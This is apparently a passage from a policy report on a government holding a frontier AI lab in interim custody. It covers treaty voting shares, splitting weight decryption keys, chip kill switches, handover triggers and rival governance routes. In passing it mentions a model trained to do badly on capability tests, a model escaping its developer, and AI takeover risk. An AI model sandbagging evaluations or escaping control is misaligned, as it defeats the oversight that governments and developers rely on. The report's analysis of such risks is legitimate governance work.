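If the government gains control gradually, through contracts and designations, it may never ask Congress for a founding law. Congress would then have to attach these conditions to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Forethought identifies as the most regular opportunity to set new rules on government AI.

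## Rules that could bind the custodian to a handover

A later Congress can repeal any condition that an earlier one put on custody, and foreign governments have no vote there. A handover would be safer if the custodian state could not cancel it alone. That would require a treaty that gives other countries votes. Those countries would probably also need physical control over some of the weights and chips, because a government that has everything it needs to run the lab can ignore a vote.

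The most detailed draft is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026. He designed it for a coalition, but a custodian could sign the same text before taking over a lab, or adopt it as the terms of the handover. MacAskill is sure that many of the specifics are wrong and offers them to give others something definite to criticise.

### Votes under "Intelsat for AGI"

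The nine founding members would pay for the project and vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. The project would sell the last 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. Forethought wants fixed voting weights because AI might allow very fast population growth, including growth in digital citizens. If votes depended on population, a country could take over the project by outgrowing the rest.

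A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include the choice of lab, limits on the model specification, model deployment, the release of weights and treaty amendments. The other countries have 48% of the votes between them, so they could not pass any of these without the United States. The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. Forethought describes the aim as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

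Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty for its own breach. A rule that no country may vote on its own compliance would fix this, but the draft doesn't contain one.

The two-thirds test may also be weaker than it looks, because the draft leaves open whether it applies to all equity or only to voting equity. The table gives this report's calculation for voting equity only.

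| Equity without votes | American share of the votes | Can the United States pass major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52/100 = 52.0% | No |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| The 23% for sale | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for sale to give the United States two-thirds of the votes in this way, which seems unlikely. But unsold shares presumably carry no votes either, and the project would sell them in stages, so the United States might start with 67.5%. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership. In that case, the United States would have two-thirds whenever at least 12 of the 23 points were unsold or owned by companies.

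MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so any four could block it. The draft treaty's voting clause omits this requirement. Without it, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the treaty by itself, including the clause that makes the arrangement temporary. The drafters could fix this by adding the requirement to the treaty and measuring the two-thirds voting threshold against all equity, sold or unsold.

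Large members have accepted such limits before. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) covers ITER, a fusion research project whose members include the European Union, the United States, China, Russia and India. The EU has about 45% of the votes, but many decisions must be unanimous. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block one alone. The International Seabed Authority requires separate consent from several blocs of countries, much as the plan in MacAskill's summary requires the founders' consent. The United States stayed out after failing to get weighted voting. The overview is informal, took about 20 hours and drew heavily on conversations with language models, so it is better as a source of examples than as proof of what works.

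### If the renegotiation fails

The draft treaty has a deadline for permanent terms, five years after AGI or 2045 at the latest, but no rule for what happens if the members miss it.

If the interim terms continued, as they did at Intelsat, the United States could keep its 52% by negotiating slowly. If the treaty lapsed, every member would be freed from its obligations and would keep whatever was on its own territory. For the United States, that would be half of the project's data centres and very likely the company that built the models. As the strongest member, the United States could easily accept either outcome, and it could also veto any permanent agreement that took the form of an amendment.

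A default would help the other members only if the custodian disliked it. At the deadline, the treaty could cut the American vote to 40%, the cap Intelsat adopted in 1973, or forbid new frontier training runs until the founders had agreed on permanent terms. A training freeze would put some pressure on everyone, though a country that was behind might be happy to let it last. The members would have to write the default into the original treaty, because the United States would have little reason to accept it later.

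### Splitting the weights

MacAskill's plan would split the encrypted weights among the founders and require two-thirds of them to agree before the weights could be decrypted. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his proposal, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which turns a secret number into several shares. In practice, the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights.

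Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

The computer gives one country the point (1, 10), another the point (2, 13) and the third the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, which is the secret. A single country learns nothing useful, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so one share gives no hint of the secret. To require six of nine founders, the computer would use a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

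With that threshold, the United States could not decrypt the weights alone, but six of the other eight founders could decrypt them without it if they had the encrypted file. The custodian would no longer be the only country able to continue the project.

The protection from splitting the key largely ends once the model is running, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Whoever controls the building and the staff may then be able to copy them. A custodian could also keep copies of every model it trained before the key was split. Splitting the key would therefore protect future models much better than existing ones.

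A method called model locking would help with future models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can test the model but cannot run it outside authorised machines unless an oversight body releases a key. The release could require joint approval from several parties. The custodian could then train a model without ever having a usable copy of its own.

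*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes one small trial of shared control over a running model. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They put a model and a set of biology data into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that hid each side's material from the other. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, released in 2019, and both it and the data were already public, so nobody had a reason to cheat, as a government that wanted to keep a frontier model for itself would.

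Inspectors would struggle to monitor a running model because they would have to find every copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in a few buildings where another country can check the security, including protection against insiders. It adds that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. During interim custody, the custodian itself is the insider, and it would have to let foreigners inspect its most secret sites.

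### Data centres abroad and kill switches

If the US government seized the half of the project's data centres that are on American soil, the other founders could keep working in theirs, provided they could decrypt a recent model and had people who knew how to work with it. The seizure would then give the United States a lead instead of a monopoly. That lead could still be large, because a government that had broken the treaty could also take over commercial data centres at home.

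MacAskill would therefore add kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. He concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this".

An ordinary off-switch at an American data centre would be useless against American soldiers, so the switch would have to be inside the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. Thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each perform a small, essential task. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authorities, who sign it with a secret key and return it as a licence for a limited amount of work. The circuit has no allowance when the chip powers up, and stops when its allowance runs out. If a government cut its data centres off from the outside world, they would soon stop. Ten thousand of these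 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

Existing chips don't have these circuits, so a custodian could keep using the ones it already owned. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret, privately run project with about $1 billion to spend. He treats a government that openly tries to unlock its own chips as a harder test, and a custodian would be such a government. American companies also design most of the leading AI chips, and Washington could pressure them to add a hidden way around the switch. To check for one, other countries would have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds such controls feasible in principle but unevenly developed. It also warns that they depend on a few countries making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. If China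 were the custodian and used its own chips, foreign governments would have no factory where they could insist on a switch.

A kill switch could also invite attack or blackmail. If every founder could stop the project alone, a hostile state would need to hack, bribe or threaten only the weakest of nine governments, and any founder could demand a larger share of the profits. Suppose that each founder has a 5% chance per year of misusing its switch or losing control of it, and that these failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in a year is

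1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

If stopping the project took four founders, the chance would be below 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and real failures would not be independent, because one group of hackers could attack all nine governments. Still, a licence that needs six of nine signatures is far harder to abuse than nine separate switches, and the United States could not issue the licence alone.

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, suggested a milder version that Washington might accept. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. Nobody could then use a switch to blackmail the United States, but the United States would keep its own chips if it broke the treaty.

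Expiring licences would also mean that the chips stopped working if talks failed and nobody agreed to renew them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that enforce a set of rules for, say, three months and then lock unless the approving states sign new ones. If every approver had to sign, any of them could demand concessions by refusing. The worst case would be a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips, since its refusal would disable only everyone else's. The paper suggests letting a majority extend the old rules while talks continue. That would make it harder for one state to extract concessions, but a majority that liked the old rules could keep extending them.

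A better fallback would let chips keep running approved models for ordinary work but not for frontier research. Hospitals and businesses would keep their AI during a deadlock, while the custodian would lose the means to pull further ahead. According to the paper, this would likely be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology. The companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), notes that an update could also change who must approve later updates. Six founders could use such an update to remove the other three as signatories, so changes to the list of signatories should need more signatures than ordinary updates.

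### When the transfer should happen

A fixed handover date needs the least verification, because inspectors only have to check that the new body can run the lab without the custodian's help. But nobody knows how capable AI will be on that date.

A capability threshold follows the technology more closely, but someone has to measure it. MacAskill's expert committee would need to test the lab's best models, including unreleased ones, before it could declare that AGI had arrived. A custodian that wanted more time could hide a model or train it to do badly on the tests. A threshold well below AGI, such as AI doing half of the lab's research, would give other countries more time to respond, but the committee would need the lab's internal records to confirm that the lab had reached it.

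A custodian's treaty could use a compute limit to trigger a transfer, since compute is easier to measure than capability. The draft treaty already forbids members to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approves. It also requires oversight to check that they are not teaching the model to automate AI research. Inspectors could estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the power they use. The project would have to keep adjusting the limit, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

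Forethought also proposes a global convention that would begin when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems an intelligence explosion would bring. Forethought admits it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

A custodian with a year's lead would lose little by pausing for a month, and other governments could bargain before the lead grew. But a month is very little time to negotiate. Intelsat's permanent agreement took 27 months, and far less was at stake. The convention could probably do no more than finish and sign texts that officials had drafted in advance. If it failed, the United States would be free to resume development on the 31st day. Other countries would have more influence if development could resume only with their consent.

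Other governments would also want proof that the pause was real. Inspectors would have to check that no large training run was under way and that existing models were not doing AI research that could speed up the next run once the month ended. These checks would need groundwork. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends preparing for a treaty by tracking AI chips, sharing the locations of large data centres and setting up hotlines between governments. Even then, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open whether inspectors would need to cover sites with more than 1,000 leading chips or only those with more than 100,000. A government could also report some chips as lost and move them to a secret site. This would be less tempting if chips needed regular licence renewals, because the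 missing ones would stop working.

Combining these triggers is safer, because a custodian that evaded one might still set off another. A treaty for interim custody could keep MacAskill's deadline, add a compute limit, and let six of the nine founders demand the transfer at any time.

### What excluded countries would get

Most countries would have no founding seat, and some of them could steal the weights or attack the project. Forethought wants to give them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly to make such attacks less likely. It is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project.

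Under MacAskill's draft, countries in good standing would receive part of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and the right to trade in AI products. They would also get a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade. Half of the 10% equity reserve would be split equally among countries and half by population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, India would get about 0.9% of the project and Norway about 0.03%. Those small shares could be worth a great deal if AGI did most of the world's work.

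*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries on moral grounds, because everyone bears some of the risk, and on practical grounds, because misuse of AI in a poor country could harm rich ones. Under its plan for an American-led partnership, licensed companies or public bodies in each participating country could adapt the model and sell access locally.

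Profits and online access are easy to withdraw, however. A custodian that had become dominant could stop paying, and the countries that depended on its models would have little to retaliate with. The paper on flexible hardware guarantees describes a more durable arrangement, in which the custodian would install a model on secure chips in another country. That country could use the model in private but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the custodian could not take the model back.

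The same paper distinguishes two kinds of assurance that a country behind in AI might seek. A sovereignty guarantee is a promise not to threaten other states, for example by developing missile defences that would make their nuclear weapons useless. A balance-of-power guarantee limits how far ahead the leader can get, through caps on compute, shared models or a mutual veto. The leader will prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because that lets it keep its advantage. But inspectors cannot easily look for weapons that nobody has invented, and the weaker state might have no way to respond once they appeared. China would therefore have good reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while its army and economy still gave it leverage. MacAskill's draft mainly offers China a promise of sovereignty and an invitation to buy shares.

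### What each device changes for the custodian

In the simple model of the custodian's choice, a government hands over control if

qL + B ≥ (1 − s)V

Here V is the value of control, s is the share kept after a transfer, q is the chance of punishment, L is the loss from punishment, and B is the benefit of keeping the promise. The devices affect different terms in this condition, and most have drawbacks.

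| Device | Effect in the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weights | Lowers V, because the custodian cannot use new models alone | Fails if the custodian has a usable copy |
| Data centres abroad | Lowers V, because others can continue the project | The custodian may seize commercial sites at home |
| Kill switches and expiring licences | Raise q and L | Blackmail could lower s |
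| A 52% vote for the custodian | Raises s | Other countries gain less control |
| An early trigger | Makes the choice fall due while V is low and q is high | Other countries may not be ready to take over |
| Inspections | Raise q, because cheating is easier to detect | Inspectors may miss secret sites |
| Shared costs and secure chip supplies | Raise B | Worth less to a custodian that can make its own chips |
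| Benefits for excluded countries | Raise B, by making theft and attack less likely | The custodian can withdraw many of them |

In the later period of the earlier example, even certain punishment could not persuade the custodian to give up control. Now suppose that split weights and foreign data centres reduce the value of refusing from 400 to 250, while a transfer is still worth 200. In the formula, V falls to 250 and s rises to 0.8. The custodian gives up only 50 by transferring control. With L still at 120 and B at 10, it will do so if

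120q + 10 ≥ 50

A one-in-three chance of punishment is then enough. Like the other figures, 250 is invented, but the example shows why devices that make the lab less useful to a government acting alone can do more than threats.

The paper on hardware guarantees gets a more hopeful result from a different model, in which two rival blocs decide whether to stay in an agreement. If each bloc values winning the race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in. But a custodian with a long lead might put its chance of winning well above 75%. Forethought's 2025 study of Intelsat left open whether anyone could technically enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

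The custodian is most likely to agree to these devices early, while allies still have leverage, but designing new chips and building data centres abroad takes years. If the founders ordered them only after custody began, the custodian might finish its most important models on hardware that nobody else could switch off.

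## Whether other routes carry less risk

Interim custody could be dangerous and still be the best option. The main alternatives are to regulate several competing companies, open their ownership to investors worldwide, or put a coalition of states in charge from the start. The United States and China could also agree to slow AI development and make the research public, which is the core of a 2026 proposal called Plan A.

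| Route | Who controls the models | What checks remain | How soon it could start | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim custody | The custodian's executive | Its courts, legislature and staff, and foreign leverage at first | Quickly, in a crisis | The custodian keeps the lab |
| Several regulated companies | Executives and boards, within the law | Rival labs, regulators and courts | The companies exist, but most of the rules do not | Companies race, or one pulls far ahead |
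| Open global investment | Boards and shareholders | Company and government can refuse each other | Partly in place | The host government takes the company |
| Coalition project | Member states, by vote | Governments that can oppose one another | Probably after years of talks | Members keep whatever is on their soil |
| Plan A | Dozens of companies under a US–China deal | Public research, audits and threats against compute | After a deal, in 2029 in its scenario | The race resumes, perhaps with more chips |

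### Several regulated companies

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the Western labs into one project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. But they call the question very unclear, and their firmest claim is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. The main benefit they expect from a merger is less racing between Western companies, and they think regulation could achieve much of that without one.

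In one version of this route, companies would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. To prevent a decisive lead, the government could make the leading company sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules could make a decisive lead very unlikely if the government implemented them well. A custodian state could adopt the same rules, but it would have to enforce them against itself.

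Some people support custody because they expect AI development to end up in a single project eventually and want that project to be a good one. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and a government can get the AI it needs for defence through contracts.

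Readers who replied to the study objected, among other things, that every additional project is another chance for somebody to build a catastrophic model. To use invented numbers, if each of five projects had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%. A single project would then be safer on this count only if its own risk stayed below that level, and a government rushing to beat China might exceed it.

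Other readers doubted that several companies could ever be as secure as one, since a thief only has to steal from the least secure company. Some expected a merger to slow progress greatly, while others expected pooled compute to speed it up. Some also worried about whom a president would appoint to run a single project, because no rival project could make up for a bad choice.

The risk that regulation will fail is the most common argument against relying on companies, but it is a weak reason to give the government custody of a lab. Regulation may well fail, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that good regulation and a good national project both depend on the same government doing its job well. A government that cannot write and enforce rules for five companies is unlikely to run the most powerful one responsibly.

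### Investors around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership instead of moving it to a state. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including in rival countries. The host government, in his main example the United States, would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products. It would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

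In his illustration, all shares earn the same profit but carry different numbers of votes. Anyone could buy Class A shares, with one vote each. Citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could also buy Class B shares, with ten votes each. Class C shares, with 1,000 votes each, could go to founders and other key parties. A cap of perhaps 20% would limit any single foreign country's holding.

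Bostrom argues that this would be more representative than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. The calculation lines people up from the smallest stake to the largest and plots the share of the total that each fraction of the population owns. Bostrom assumes that every American has an equal stake in the national project and nobody else has any. The line therefore stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises straight to 100%. The area under it is a thin triangle:

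B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

G = 1 − 2B = 0.958 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that world stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of between 0.90 and 0.92, which makes the stock market slightly less unequal than the national project. Nobody publishes a standard figure, so he starts from about 0.89 for all wealth and raises it because rich people own an even larger share of financial assets.

The comparison is a poor guide to who would hold power. If a fraction p of humanity shares a project equally and everyone else gets nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p. A coalition with a tenth of the world's people would score 0.90, the same as Bostrom's best estimate for stocks. A Chinese national project would score about 0.83, more equal than either, because China has about 17% of the world's people. Yet Chinese citizens could not vote out the leaders who controlled it. The formula assumes that citizens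 share control equally, which Bostrom calls optimistic for the United States.

The figure for stocks also measures ownership, but Bostrom's share classes separate ownership from votes. If founders held 1% of the shares as Class C and the public held 99% as Class A, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Even with ordinary shares, three fund managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom compares these managers to elected representatives, but in an election each voter has one vote regardless of wealth.

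His proposal has better arguments in its favour than the Gini comparison. It could start at once, because some of the companies behind frontier AI are already publicly traded, and it relies on property law that courts have enforced for centuries. Foreign elites with money in an American lab would have less reason to sabotage it. A dangerous project would also need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas under custody the government's consent would be enough.

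That double veto could weaken when it mattered most. Bostrom expects that in a very fast intelligence explosion, ordinary regulation would be too slow, and the company might need unusually close ties to the government, perhaps a formal partnership. He also thinks AGI companies may be easier political targets than arms makers, because they could earn enormous profits while people blamed them for lost jobs. Overseas data centres and foreign control over shutdown keys would make seizure harder, but the host government would have to allow both. In one version of the plan, the government suppresses competitors so that a single company can lead. That would remove the rival labs that Hadshar and Davidson want to keep, though Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

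Critics also object on moral grounds that the plan would give legitimacy, and possibly vast wealth, to founders and early investors who, they believe, made the world more dangerous by starting the race. Defenders can answer that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax the largest gains heavily without confiscating everything. But those taxes would redistribute profits without reducing the founders' voting power.

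### Several governments from the start

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* prefers a government project to a private one, and a project run by several governments to one run by a single government. By default, a company's AI would obey its chief executive or its board. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. If the board kept control, the largest shareholders would still have power that normally belongs to a state.

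Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States would refuse to give up enough power for a global democracy. It also makes a rough calculation of moral diversity, in which moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters represents a hundred million times as many people, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only another factor of about ten. By that count, a national project that stayed democratic would be almost as good as a coalition, because the United States alone has more than 300 million people. The case for a coalition therefore depends on the protection it would offer if one member stopped being a democracy.

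These reasons from Forethought apply if the first project might become a world government. They are not an overall verdict, and they are compatible with Hadshar and Davidson's preference for several projects. A coalition that merged all its members' labs would divide power among governments but still leave the public with only one supplier. It would be safer if it let other companies continue, even if they were some way behind.

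Allied projects differ in how much the United States would control. The American-led partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* could start sooner than a project among equals, but the United States might end up with about as much power as a custodian state. The same is true of Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", which would give the United States a narrow majority.

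*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, addresses "bridge powers", its term for middle powers that could pool their resources. It argues that valuable industries will want AI tools they can control and trust to be reliable before using them widely. Countries with strong data protection and the rule of law could meet that demand, keep their sovereignty and gain more say over global rules. Its precedents are Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

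A middle-power project could be useful even if it did not reach AGI first. It could sell AI to people whom a custodian had cut off. It would also have secure data centres, trained researchers and working rules for joint decisions, so it would be ready to take over if the custodian later agreed to a handover. But it would do little to restrain a custodian that had already gained a decisive lead.

Bostrom doubts that any large joint project could keep up. It would require huge public funding, negotiations would be slow, and its multinational staff would make it hard to keep out spies, a problem particle physicists rarely face. A joint project also would not end competition by itself. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat with their own system, Intersputnik, and several other countries launched national or regional satellites. To end competition, members would have to forbid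 rival projects at home and persuade outsiders to do the same.

### Public research and a slower pace

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, released in July 2026, rejects the idea that anyone should hold a secret lead. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the race ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *Plan A*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The group's default scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

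Under one possible deal, two countries would know where the main concentrations of AI chips were, audit data centres and share control of the chip supply. They would also accept that each side could destroy the other's AI chips if the deal broke down, which is called "mutually assured compute destruction". *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an arrangement in which anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Governments that disliked a line of research would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

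Such a deal would address the concentration of power more directly than a promised handover, because no government would have exclusive knowledge to hand over. The AI Futures Project warns that, without one, a tiny group or even one person could control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The warning is about company leaders, but a president with exclusive access to a lab's models would be in the same position.

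The group compares Plan A with four other strategies, which Mowshowitz summarises as gaining time by sabotaging China's efforts, using an American lead to proceed cautiously, racing to superintelligence, and shutting development down. A custodian state could adopt any of these four, so other countries would learn little about its intentions from its taking control.

The group has not ruled out a central project either. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Thomas Larsen, 2026) includes a "CERN for AI" among the ideas that might compete with Plan A. Under this idea, one international project would develop frontier AI, and regulation would keep all other projects well behind. Another candidate, which could start without Chinese consent, begins with strict domestic regulation and seeks an international deal later if other countries do not follow.

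Many critics expect Washington and Beijing to refuse the deal. Others think superintelligence is far away, or that controls on compute would lead to authoritarian government. Mowshowitz thinks the plan deserves serious work but does not endorse it. The plan also calls for talks about a disputed experiment, and perhaps a ban, but leaves open who decides when the talks fail. Two rivals might hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without a clearer procedure.

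Tom Davidson's criticism is that developers could quickly redirect chips to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. Companies would have kept building data centres while rules stopped them from using the chips for that research, and he calls this extra compute "dry tinder". Larsen estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held in reverse, a transition that would have taken three years could take six months once the chips became available. Larsen suggests a variant that limits the chips themselves, which would also be easier to enforce.

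Time is the other obstacle. AI Futures Project judged in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that in 2025 only a handful of people across the three branches of the American government understood what was happening in AI. If the breakthrough comes before enough officials understand, companies or a hastily created national project will already be in control. Plan A might then be a better goal for a custodian than a treaty that transfers its lab to a new international owner, because the custodian could publish its research as soon as other governments accepted the same rules, without waiting for anyone to build a multilateral body.

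### Public ownership now, or no state control

Some people object to interim custody because they want public control to be permanent. Ackerman proposes nationalising the leading labs, and Schneier on Security proposes both nationalising them and running their compute as a public utility.

Running the lab as a public utility, with no promise of a handover, avoids the risk under custody that the government will break such a promise. A utility could also be legally required to serve everyone at a regulated price, which would give opposition parties, courts and newspapers better access than a secret military project would. The government could use public spending to share part of the income with people who lose their jobs to AI.

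But Ackerman's objection to leaving such a weapon with oligarchs also applies to presidents, who already command an army. A utility would need managers whom the president could not fire over which customers they served, and Congress would find it hard to give them that protection after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Permanent ownership by one country would also give foreigners no date, even an uncertain one, when they could expect a share of control.

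Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, rejects government control altogether. His history of calls for central management of new communications technologies is a useful warning that governments can exaggerate a danger and keep the powers they gain from it. The Department of War's retaliation against Anthropic supports his concern, since officials did this without owning any shares in the company.

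But earlier communications technologies did not improve themselves or replace soldiers. If AI is an ordinary technology, Thierer is right that custody would do a lot of damage for little benefit, and competition and ordinary law should be enough. If an intelligence explosion happens, relying on competition and ordinary law could leave a few executives with more power than any earlier company has had. Since nobody knows which will happen, rules that keep several labs in business have an advantage over both positions, because they would do less damage than nationalisation if the fears are exaggerated and would leave somebody able to resist if the fears are correct.

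### When custody would be the least bad option

Custody by one state is easiest to justify in an emergency that a company cannot handle and no multilateral body is ready to manage. Suppose foreign agents are copying a lab's weights, or a model has escaped its developer's control, and the company cannot or will not respond. Negotiating a treaty would take too long, but a government could guard the buildings, disconnect the servers and stop training within days. It would not need authority over the model specification to do this, and it could leave other labs alone unless they faced the same danger.

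The question is harder if one company pulls so far ahead that no rival can check it. Regulating competitors would then do little, and the choice would be between control by the company's chief executive and control by a government. In a country with independent courts and real elections, the government is probably safer while it still depends on human officials and soldiers.

Hadshar and Davidson list several discoveries that would make a single project look better:

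- only one project can be made secure enough;
- regulation cannot restrain the race between companies;
- China lacks the compute to respond with a faster programme of its own;
- somebody designs reliable safeguards against a coup;
- AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons is much more likely than they think.

Before taking control of a lab, officials could ask security experts to test whether several labs can resist the same attack, and ask analysts to estimate China's supply of chips. The probability of an AI takeover is much harder to estimate, and people who disagree about it will continue to disagree about whether a government should take control.

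An emergency would not excuse a badly designed project. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless central project "may do more damage to national security than the status quo". The government should have the law, the board and the auditors ready in advance, even if it hopes never to use them. It could also invite allied inspectors and give other states some of the decryption keys on the first day, while a larger coalition was still forming. If it has time to arrange that but refuses, it can no longer cite the emergency as its reason for acting alone.

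These conditions are much harder to meet in China. Chinese custody might still be better than letting criminals steal a dangerous model or letting an unsafe one run. Other countries would have to judge that custody by whether Beijing admitted inspectors and shared control early, since no domestic institution could force it to later.
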